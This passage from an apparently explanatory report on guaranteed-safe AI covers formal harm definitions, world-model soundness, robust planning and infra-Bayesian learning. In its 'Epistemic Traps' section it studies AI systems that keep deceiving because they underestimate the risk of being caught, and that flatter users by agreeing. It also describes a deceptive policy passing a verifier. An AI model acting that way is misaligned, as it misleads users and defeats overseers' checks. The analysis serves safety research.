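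Their definition starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. One variable is the outcome for the person concerned. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and a default utility d serves as the standard of comparison. An action x that leads to outcome o harms the person if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default.
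- **H2:** There is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The test for causation replaces x with x′ while holding some of the other variables at their actual values. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees, because the refugees were already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees survive, so the bombing caused their deaths. The same test shows that the power cut harmed the hospital, because if we hold fixed that there was no city-wide blackout, the hospital would have had power without the cut.

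The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default plausibly includes one, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, there is no harm. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, but it is also a risk for a safety specification, because setting the default too low excludes real losses from the definition of harm.

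Their example of a self-driving car shows how much a finding of harm can depend on the model. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in eight seconds. Bob, the driver, is assumed to need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Suppose being uninjured has utility 1, the fence injury 0.5 and the collision 0, and the default utility is 1. H1 holds because the utility of the fence injury is below the default. H2 holds because, with the absence of a collision held fixed, Bob would have been uninjured if the car had not steered into the fence. Under the definition, the car therefore harmed him.

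The manufacturer can reply that the alternative was worse. Beckers and colleagues define *strict* harm by adding a condition, H3, that the actual outcome is no better than what the alternative would really have produced. Doing nothing would have led to the collision, with a utility of 0, so steering into the fence was not strict harm. But Bob claims that he would have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him, but the definition does not settle whether either condition holds.

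In the two-option model, a specification that forbids all harm would leave the car with no permitted action, while one that forbids only strict harm would permit hitting the fence. However, a manufacturer could then get a proof of compliance by leaving the alert out of the model, so an auditor would have to check which alternatives the model includes as well as the wording of the definition.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that the definition counts some harmless actions as harmful because it leaves too much freedom in choosing which facts to hold fixed. Their own account compares an action with a default action, much as the do-nothing specification does. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default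 action, Richens, Beard and Thompson's account implies that the doctor did no harm. For a gatekeeper, counting too much as harm is usually the safer error, though it can make a specification impossible to satisfy.

Dalrymple and colleagues start from a version of Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, but say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". One reason is that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to be manageable because practical models will have few variables, but a model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect would have many.

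### Can a specification capture what people mean by safety?

A common objection is that no formal specification will capture what people mean by safety, so an AI can exploit the difference. Computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects similarly that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". An open world can contain things the designers have not represented, and Dietterich argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of what the designers do not know, which is impossible. That seems right for unconditional claims about the world. Claims in guaranteed-safe AI are instead relative to a model, though the objection still affects how useful those claims are.

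Ammann replies that designers do not have to formalise all human preferences. They can specify which states are acceptable in a particular setting, or verify only that a backup controller could still restore safety. This is a good reply for the water tank and the DNA synthesiser, where specialists can name the important variables or approve the outputs. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because it leaves the objection unanswered for open-ended tasks. Ammann says that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable.

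Another reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that most other approaches to AI safety have the same difficulty, because they also need a formal specification or at least a formal statement of what the AI should optimise. This is a fair answer to anyone who proposes replacing guaranteed-safe AI with a different formal objective, but it does not make a guarantee any stronger. The shared weakness may even do more damage in guaranteed-safe AI if people rely more on a system because it comes with a proof.

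Ammann also argues that a formal specification is explicit, so many people can audit it. Ammann contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles but leaves unclear how they affect its behaviour. An explicit text lets outsiders identify a missing rule, but this helps only if they can tell what the text permits.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, to each judge 30 temporal-logic specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan that met it would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

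More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly but also approved specifications with a gap that allowed a losing plan. Participants familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference.

Siu and colleagues caution against applying these figures directly to real systems, since the task was new to everyone and professional reviewers might have better training. But the formulas had at most 49 symbols and all the opponents stood still, so a specification for a hospital or a power grid would be much harder to judge. Publishing a specification is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood it, though the experiment doesn't show that auditing is useless.

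AI-generated counterexamples may be a better answer. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to find surprising implications of a draft, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI find cases where two candidate specifications differ. Reviewers could then judge a concrete plan instead of imagining every plan a formula allows. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example behaviours alongside specifications, though they did not test whether this helps.

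How well this works will depend partly on the search. If the system looking for counterexamples is much less capable than the AI that proposes plans, the proposer may find gaps that the reviewers never see. The search is also limited by the world model. For the water tank, the search might produce a plan that leaves the valve open all day. The model contains no stream, but a reviewer who sees the plan may ask where the water goes. If the water also carried a pollutant that the model left out, even an ordinary-looking plan could cause harm, and reviewers would have little reason to question it.

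## Building the world model

A proof covers only what the world model allows to happen, so engineers have to decide how much of the world to include and how precisely to describe it. They can leave much of the description vague, as long as the model never rules out something that can really happen.

### Sound models and exact models

A safety proof needs a sound model, meaning one that includes every outcome the real system can produce. The model doesn't have to be exact, so it can also include outcomes the real system can't produce. If no outcome in a sound model is harmful, then no real outcome is harmful either. The only error the extra outcomes can cause is to make a safe plan fail the check.

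Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for this in a footnote. In slightly different notation, it is

f ; a ⪯ a ; g

- **f** is how the real system changes. It takes a real state and returns a probability distribution over the next real state.
- **a** is the abstraction. It takes a real state and returns the set of model states that represent it.
- **g** is how the model changes. It takes a model state and returns a probability distribution over the next model state.
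- The semicolon means "do the left-hand step, then the right-hand step", and ⪯ means "is covered by".

The left-hand side advances the world one step and then translates the result into the model's terms, while the right-hand side translates first and then advances the model. The condition requires the right-hand side to cover everything on the left for every starting state of the world.

The water tank shows how this works if we ignore probabilities and let the model return a set of possible next states. Suppose the model records temperatures only in whole degrees, rounded down. The water is at 43.7°C, so the model records 43. The heater is on, the valve is shut and no heat escapes. Because the heater adds at most 2°C a minute, the model allows 43, 44 or 45 a minute later. The real heater adds 1.6°C, bringing the water to 45.3°C, which the model would record as 45, a value in the set. A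 faulty heater that added 3°C would bring the water to 46.7°C. The model does not allow 46, so it is unsound for that heater, and a proof based on it could fail.

A model in which anything can happen is sound, but nobody could use it to prove a useful plan safe. Less extreme vagueness also limits what the controller can do. If the engineers knew only that the heater adds at most 20°C a minute, the controller would have to wait for a reading below 28°C, instead of 46°C, before turning it on with the same margin. Operators who want hotter water therefore have a reason to tighten the model, but each tightening adds a claim about the heater that could be false.

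Some models work well although nobody has shown that they are sound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The simulation used three extra springs to approximate the hardest part, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that this abstraction has no certified error bound, so nobody knows how far the springs can depart from real rubber. The missing bound hardly matters in table tennis, where an error loses a point and the engineers can watch thousands of shots, but it would matter much more if the first large error caused a disaster.

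### Where models come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no explicit model) to level 5. The levels in between differ in what they are likely to leave out. Suppose a company wants an AI system to operate the gates of a dam without flooding the town downstream.

The company could build a black-box simulator (level 1) by training a neural network on forty years of rainfall, gate position and river level records. It might predict ordinary days very well, but it would be least reliable for combinations of gate positions that no operator had tried. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. Engineers also can't read a neural network to see what it has missed.

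At level 2, the system learns a probability distribution over causal models, each of which is an explicit theory of how rain, soil and gates affect the river. Bayesian inference gives more weight to theories that explain the data better. If several theories fit, the system stays uncertain between them, which reduces the risk of false confidence. Exact inference usually takes too much computation, but some approximations improve as computation increases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether the result gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. However, more computation only improves the weights of theories the system can express. If none of them allows a landslide into the reservoir, the system will never predict one, and the check will reveal this only if one of the scientists' models includes landslides.

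At level 3, human experts audit every part of the model. For example, an AI system might write the model as a readable program for hydrologists to check. They would probably notice if it left out landslides, but they would be less likely to notice a missing detail from outside their field, such as a campsite that opens on the riverbank each summer.

A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics. Here f is a set of equations, so a proof checker can confirm the soundness condition. At lower levels, f is usually the behaviour of the real river, and only observation can support the condition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proofs from physics would take an immense amount of computation, and suggest building such models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms.

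Even a perfect physical theory would leave out the facts about this particular dam, such as a crack in the concrete. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. This removes the model gap, but very little about floods can then be proved, because in some possible world opening any gate would flood the town. Engineers can also mix levels, using strict models of their own equipment and weaker ones of society. The town's guarantee would then be only as reliable as the weakest model in its proof.

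### People as sets of possible behaviours

The town also contains people, whose behaviour is much harder to predict than a gate's. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose giving the model a set of things each person might do, without saying which is likely. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every combination of behaviours in the set.

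This can work well for physical movement. The hospital robot, for example, must stand still whenever somebody is within half a metre. Suppose it travels at 1 metre per second, measures distances ten times a second and can stop instantly. The model assumes that people may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, so the gap between the robot and a person can shrink by at most 0.3 metres between measurements. If the robot stops whenever the measured distance is below 0.8 metres, it will never be moving with somebody closer than 0.5 metres. The proof doesn't depend on why people walk where they do. The guarantee fails if someone runs at 4 metres per second, because the gap could then shrink to 0.3 metres while the robot was still moving.

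The method is much less useful when the AI affects people through what it tells them. Suppose the robot can display messages to visitors. If the model allows every physically possible response to a message, then every message has some response that ends in an injury, and no message can be proven safe. The engineers can exclude some responses, but each exclusion is a claim about psychology, and a persuasive AI might find a message that produces a response they excluded.

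Ammann says that guaranteed-safe AI is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individuals, unless something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. An electricity company can predict the demand of a million households fairly well because their choices tend to average out. But this depends on the choices being largely independent. If an AI sends every household the same message about prices, they may all switch on their heaters at once. A model based on past demand would then be least reliable for the plans that let the AI influence households most.

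### Planners that exploit model errors

An optimiser tends to choose plans whose value the model overestimates, for the same reason that it tends to choose plans that exploit a gap in the specification. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) demonstrated this in *World Models*, using a video game in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network to simulate the game from 10,000 rounds of random play, trained a controller entirely inside the simulation, and then tested it in the real game.

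In early runs, the controller sometimes found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how much randomness the simulation contained. With very little randomness, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did. The controller averaged 2,086 in that simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 for random play. With more randomness, it averaged 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. With even more, both scores fell to about 750.

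A proof that the controller would survive 2,000 steps in the least random simulation could have been valid but useless for predicting how it would perform in the real game. Adding randomness helped because the controller could no longer rely on details that were wrong in the simulation, roughly as a looser model helps a verifier. But Ha and Schmidhuber chose the amount of randomness by trying several values in the real game, which a developer could not safely do with a system that might cause a catastrophe on its first attempt.

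### Epistemic traps

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *Epistemic Traps* that an AI can fail to correct such errors however long it learns from the results of its actions. They study an AI that fits a model to those results and then takes the action the model predicts will work best. They call the AI's set of possible models misspecified if it does not contain the environment's true behaviour, so that for at least one action even the closest model is wrong by some fixed amount.

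One of their cases is an AI that can either agree with users or correct them honestly. Suppose users approve of 60% of its agreeable answers and would approve of 80% of its honest ones, but the AI can only represent models in which the two rates add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it gets 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and goes on agreeing. Its model fits all its data because the error concerns an action it never takes. An AI that could represent the two rates separately, and had learned both, would choose honesty. Under the restriction, honesty is the sole possible long-run result only if users approve of more than half of the honest answers and less than half of the agreeable ones.

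The case most relevant to safety guarantees involves an action with a serious risk. The AI can be honest, with a known result, or deceptive, which pays more if it succeeds and does great damage to the AI's interests if somebody catches it. Let honesty be worth 60, successful deception 100 and getting caught −100. Deception is then the better choice only if the probability of getting caught is below

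(100 − 60) / (100 − (−100)) = 20%.

Suppose the true probability of getting caught is 50%, which makes deception worth 0 on average, but the AI can only represent probabilities between 1% and 10%. As the AI gets caught repeatedly, its estimate rises to 10% and stays there. At 10%, deception appears to be worth 80, so the AI keeps choosing it. It would do the same if the true probability were 90%.

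Xu and colleagues prove this for a learning agent, and their theorem does not involve a verifier. But if a verifier relied on the same models and the specification limited the probability of getting caught to 10%, the deceptive policy would pass, although in reality it would fail half the time.

The theorem depends on restrictive assumptions: there are only two actions, the AI already knows exactly what honesty leads to, the environment doesn't change, and the AI learns in a Bayesian way. Because the conclusion covers only the AI's long-run behavior, it gives no limit on how many times the AI fails before it settles down, which is crucial if a single failure could be catastrophic.

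It also does not show that every wrong set of models is dangerous. If the AI could only represent probabilities between 60% and 90%, it would still be wrong about the true 50%, but by the same theorem it would end up honest. If it could represent anything from 1% to 90%, the range would include the truth. The theorem could not then rule out the AI repeatedly returning to deception, but a verifier that checked the worst case in the range would reject the deceptive policy. The danger comes from sets whose models are all more optimistic than the truth, which soundness is supposed to prevent.

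Xu and colleagues also ran behavioural experiments on six families of language models, including versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and report that the patterns of safe and unsafe behaviour matched their predictions. The experiments did not test a planner with a verified world model, so they support the theory of learning from wrong models more directly than they support any conclusion about guaranteed-safe AI.

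### Can a proof reach the physical world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson uses the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021 to show the difference between proving something about a program and proving something about the world. Engineers verified that the program would run as designed, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit would not stop the program. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

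This is a strong objection to anyone who claims that verifying the software verifies the whole mission. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI intend to model the landing as well, so the disagreement is mainly about whether they can. Dickson's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on making these cars safe and would profit from a proof that they cannot crash. They formally verify parts of the onboard system, but they do not guarantee that the cars won't crash on the road.

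Dickson uses brain mapping to show how hard it is to measure initial conditions. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A leading 2022 simulation of a single, very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person is far out of reach.

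Ammann's reply that a model need only be sound applies to initial conditions too, because finding a limit may take far less information than making a prediction. For example, if a weight on a spring of stiffness k has total energy of at most E, it cannot be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, that is 10 centimetres. The limit holds as long as nothing adds energy, and calculating it doesn't require knowing where the weight started or simulating its movement.

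This is a good answer where there is a known scientific limit of this kind, but biology has few. Ammann's virus test models viral and human proteins only in pairs, within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, so it doesn't need to simulate a body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what proponents ask of biology to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that scientists don't know what roughly 40% of human RNA is. The virus test would need much less than a complete account of biology, but it would still need to include every route into a cell. Herpes simplex, for example, enters cells by using several of its proteins together. A test that examined one pair of proteins at a time could miss such a route, unless it rejected every viral protein that bound to a human cell.

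Omohundro disputes Dickson's claim that physics has no complete set of rules, arguing that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience and leave open only extreme conditions such as those near black holes. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and would have the specification forbid an AI from moving a system outside them. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that an AI might exploit unknown physics, but it helps much less with modeling a dam or a cell, because nobody can calculate how either behaves from particle physics. Engineers instead use approximations suited to each problem and adjust them to fit experiments, and most model gaps are likely to arise in these approximations.

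Omohundro has a better reply for equipment that people build. Engineers can design a machine that is easy to verify instead of verifying an existing one. For instance, they could fit the dam's gates with a mechanical stop, so that the model needs only a simple limit on how far the gates open. But they cannot redesign the river or the townspeople. Software doesn't always avoid the problem either. To prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in another company's database, engineers would need a model of that database that includes the bug.

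Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a convincing answer to people who would rely on testing alone, since they have to assume that future situations will resemble the tests. But a model makes assumptions explicit only about the things it includes. The tank model leaves out the overflow pipe, so a reviewer has no stated assumption about the pipe to dispute.

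Their most ambitious reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a dangerous AI needs a model that is accurate along only one route to its goal, while a verifier needs one that covers every route the AI might take. The AI's knowledge could also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can turn into a model for a proof.

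## Planning for the worst case over a set of world models

Engineers who can't be sure that any single world model is sound can use several and accept a plan only if it is safe under all of them. The guarantee then holds as long as at least one of the models is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows the guarantee to rest on a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models.

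With a distribution over world models, the verifier takes a weighted average of their predictions. A set has no weights, so the verifier uses the prediction of whichever model is worst for the plan. Sets suit Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds for choosing the weights. Sets and probabilities can also be combined, since each model in a set can make probabilistic predictions. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA aims for a modelling framework that can represent both probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty.

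### Two plans for a dam

Suppose a storm will reach the dam in a week. The specification allows at most a 1% probability that anyone in the town comes to serious harm, and an AI system proposes two plans.

Plan A holds the water back until the storm arrives and then opens the main gates. Some models predict that an old gate will stick, and others predict that it won't. Plan A's probability of harm is 5% if the gate sticks and 0.1% if it doesn't. With a weight of 8% on the models in which it sticks and 92% on the others, the average is about 0.5%. Plan B avoids the old gate by slowly releasing water in advance through an outlet at the bottom of the reservoir. Its probability of harm is between 0.1% and 0.2% under every model.

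| Plan | Estimate | Range across models | Estimate within 1%? | Worst case within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.1% to 5% | Yes | No |
| B | 0.15% | 0.1% to 0.2% | Yes | Yes |

The estimate for plan A depends heavily on the weights. With weights of 80% and 20%, the average would be about 1.1% and the plan would fail. Engineers with no evidence about the gate can't tell which weights are right, and the worst-case test doesn't require them to choose.

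Now suppose the sediment at the bottom of the reservoir contains arsenic from an old mine. Plan B would wash the arsenic into the town's drinking water, with a 20% chance of making someone seriously ill. The specification covers illness, but the models describe only rainfall, gates and river levels. Plan B therefore passes in every model, and adding more models of the same variables would not change the result.

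Plan B's narrow range is misleading. Models that leave out the same variable will agree about a plan whose main danger comes from that variable, so their agreement is good evidence only if they differ in what they include. The worst-case test may even steer an optimiser towards such plans, because it rejects plans for dangers that the models represent but disagree about, but not for dangers that no model represents.

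### Robust Markov decision processes

The dam example involves a single choice between plans, but most AI systems make a sequence of decisions. A Markov decision process describes a system that moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A robust Markov decision process gives each action a set of possible distributions over the next state instead of a single one. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for planning in such processes. The central equation is

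V(s) = maxₐ min_{P ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′) V(s′) ]

- **V(s)** is the value that the planner can guarantee from state s.
- **maxₐ** means that the planner picks the best action a.
- **𝒫(s,a)** is the set of distributions over the next state that the models allow after action a in state s. The minimum picks the distribution P in this set that is worst for the planner.
- **r(s,a)** is the immediate reward.
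- **γ** is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.
- **Σ P(s′)V(s′)** is the average value of the next state s′ under P.

For example, suppose the reservoir is high. Releasing water earns a reward of 1 and leads to a flood with probability between 10% and 30%. Waiting earns 2, because the water generates electricity, but leads to a flood with probability between 0% and 50%. The next state is worth 10 without a flood and 0 with one, and γ is 0.9. In the worst case, releasing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 and waiting is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.5, so the robust planner releases. A planner that used the middle of each range would get 8.2 for releasing and 8.75 for waiting, so it would wait.

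The verifier can use the same equation to check a limit on the probability of harm for a plan of fixed length. It sets all the rewards to 0 and γ to 1, and gives a final state the value 1 if no harm has occurred and 0 otherwise. V(s) is then the highest probability of avoiding harm that any plan can guarantee. To check one particular plan, the verifier replaces the maximum with the plan's action. If the limit is 1%, the result must be at least 0.99.

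The equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the distribution at one state places no restriction on the distribution at another. Suppose a plan opens two gates in turn that use the same grease. If the grease is thick, the first gate jams with probability 10% and the second with probability 1%. If it is thin, these figures are reversed. Either way, the chance that at least one gate jams is about 11%. The equation uses 10% for both gates, as if the grease could be thick in the first and thin in the second, and gets 19%. This overestimate is safe, because assuming rectangularity only adds possibilities, but it means that the plan would be rejected under a 15% limit even though it meets that limit.

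Without rectangularity, the verifier has to track how the unknowns at different states are connected. If jams throughout the system depend on 50 yes-or-no facts, with several facts affecting each gate, there are more than a quadrillion combinations. Some cases have shortcuts, but the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case. For example, a plan might pick one of many conditions at random and fail if that condition is true. Its worst-case probability of failure is the largest share of the conditions that can be true together, and finding that share is a standard NP-hard problem.

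In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that the 2005 methods need approximate transition probabilities for every state. An agent learning these from experience would first have to visit all the failure states that robust planning is supposed to avoid. This is a serious problem for systems that learn by trial and error, but it matters less when the ranges come from physics or from tests of separate parts, as they did for the heater in the water tank.

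Another common approach is to take the probabilities from a simulation and add a margin of error around them. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this requires a sufficiently accurate simulation. They also warn that realistic approximations often stop being accurate outside particular regions, and an optimiser may have an incentive to leave those regions.

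### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators have developed since 2020. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using it to build sound models. The theory addresses a weakness in ordinary Bayesian learning, whose strongest guarantees require the true environment to be one of the learner's hypotheses. This requirement is hard to meet when the environment contains the learner and other equally complex agents.

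*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a two-player game. Each player assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that performs well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If one player uses such a strategy, the other player's assumption is false.

Kosoy's approach allows incomplete hypotheses. A hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and it is true as long as the actual distribution is always in the set. For example, a hypothesis about a car might limit how fast the car can accelerate without predicting whether the driver will press the pedal. One of the learner's hypotheses still has to be true, but it doesn't have to describe the world completely.

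The car example comes from *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which asks how well a learner can discover such hypotheses. In each round, the learner sees a situation x and predicts a set α of possible outcomes. The prediction counts as correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x),

where y is the actual outcome and h*(x) is the set of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The first condition fails if the learner has ruled out something that then happens, which is the error that makes a world model unsound. The second fails if the learner allows something that the true hypothesis rules out, so it penalises needless caution. Kosoy proves that, depending on the class of hypotheses, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays bounded, grows roughly as √N or grows in proportion to N. These results assume that the observations fit at least one hypothesis in the class.

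A learner that has stopped making mistakes may still not have found the true hypothesis, h*, because the environment may never have produced some of the outcomes h* allows. If nobody has ever driven a car in reverse, the learner could leave reversing out of its predictions and still be correct every time. A safety proof based on what it has learned would fail the first time somebody reversed.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to learners that choose actions. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the reward that the learner could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis and the reward it actually gets:

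regret = T · maxₐ f(a) − expected total reward

T is the number of rounds, and f(a) is the worst-case expected reward of action a under the true hypothesis. The environment can pick any distribution that this hypothesis allows and can react to everything the learner has done. The theory assumes that the learner knows how outcomes determine rewards. For a task with H steps, S states and A actions, repeated T times, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows at most roughly as H√(S³AT), so the average shortfall per repetition shrinks towards zero as T grows.

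A regret bound is weaker than a safety guarantee because it limits only the total loss. If regret reaches √T over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the learner loses 1,000 units of reward. If each failure loses one unit, the bound allows about 1,000 failures, and they could all come early.

Appel and Kosoy's method is also not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method for a special case in which the average outcome satisfies unknown linear equations that also involve the action. They make further assumptions about the shape of the problem, including that rewards are linear. Their learner runs in polynomial time with regret of about √T, which is close to the best possible. However, they report that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so the method is far from handling a model of a city or a hospital.

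A simpler version of their learner shows why methods with low regret can be unsuitable for safety. It starts by guessing a small set of possible average outcomes and enlarges the set when it observes something outside it. If the set contains no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action to find out more. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case in the set. Because the set starts too small, the early worst cases are too optimistic. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but a safety verifier needs to start with a set that is too large and then narrow it.

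Infra-Bayesianism also has an unusual rule for learning from an observation. Suppose two models both give a warning light a 50% chance of coming on. If it stays off, the agent gets 0 under the first model and 1 under the second. If it comes on, the agent chooses between two actions. Action X yields 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, while action Y yields 0.3 under both.

Before seeing the light, the agent should plan to choose X. This plan is worth 0.5 on average under either model, whereas planning to choose Y is worth only 0.15 under the first. But if the light comes on and the agent considers only what can happen next, Y looks better, because it guarantees 0.3 and X guarantees nothing. The agent would then abandon its plan. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by adding to each model's score the value the agent would have received if the light had stayed off. X then scores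 0.5 under both models and remains the best choice.

This consistency has a drawback for a safety guarantee. X could turn out to be worth nothing, and the guarantee of 0.5 holds only on average over both states of the light. People who need protection after the light comes on would want a verifier that checks the worst case from that point.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two options. One option gave a reward of 1 with 70% probability and the other with 30% probability, but the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the better option also had some chance of a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered both safe and risky worlds without assigning probabilities to them.

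When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were risky. A Bayesian agent with the correct belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, so the advantage came from not needing to know the right probability. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while a Bayesian agent with the correct belief had a rate of 1.5%. But the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

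The trap in this experiment was always one of the possibilities the agent considered. The test therefore supports worst-case planning when people know what kind of danger to expect but not how likely it is. It doesn't show how the agent would cope with a danger that wasn't among its hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change.

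### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter try to cover dangers that nobody has listed. Their agent is an idealised design, not a working system. It has a countable set of world models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the models with the largest weights until their combined weight exceeds β, a number such as 0.95.
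2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward over those models.
3. It decides whether to hand the choice to a mentor, such as a human expert. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their current weights, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if the estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

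The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true environment. The set of models also contains a variant, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the data equally well, so no evidence can reduce the weight of μ_E relative to μ. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent checks. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

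The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the variant. If that weight is one in 100,000, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. With a β of 0.95, the bound is far above 1 and therefore says nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, since this would give μ more weight before the agent takes over. If μ and μ_E then had weights of about 99% and 1%, a β of 0.9999 would be enough.

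This can protect people even when the world models omit a relevant variable. Suppose the dam's operators have never kept the bottom outlet open for more than an hour. Doing so would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid plan B, even though none of its world models includes arsenic. The theorem requires no definition of harm, so it also covers some gaps in the specification. In this respect, it comes closer than the other methods to addressing the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

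Its assumptions are demanding, though. The set of world models must contain the true environment and every model in some class of computational complexity, and a program in a related class must be able to recognise E from the agent's history and next action. The agent's possible models of the mentor must include the correct one. True rewards must always exceed some fixed positive level. The set of all computable probabilistic models probably contains the true environment, but nobody could run an agent that used that set. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when the set of models is very simple.

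The protection also covers only first occurrences. If the operators once left the outlet open for a day without anyone noticing the arsenic, a precedent exists, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid doing the same. The required β also differs between events. An event that takes a complicated rule to describe will usually have a variant with very little weight, so any fixed β leaves some events uncovered. Defining one broad event helps. Cohen and Hutter show that, if a program can recognise actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take them either.

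An agent that avoids everything new also misses most improvements. It would avoid plan B just as firmly if the sediment were clean. It can still do better than its mentor by choosing more carefully among the mentor's actions. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero, but they give no limit on how long either takes.

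### Bounding harm with cautious theories

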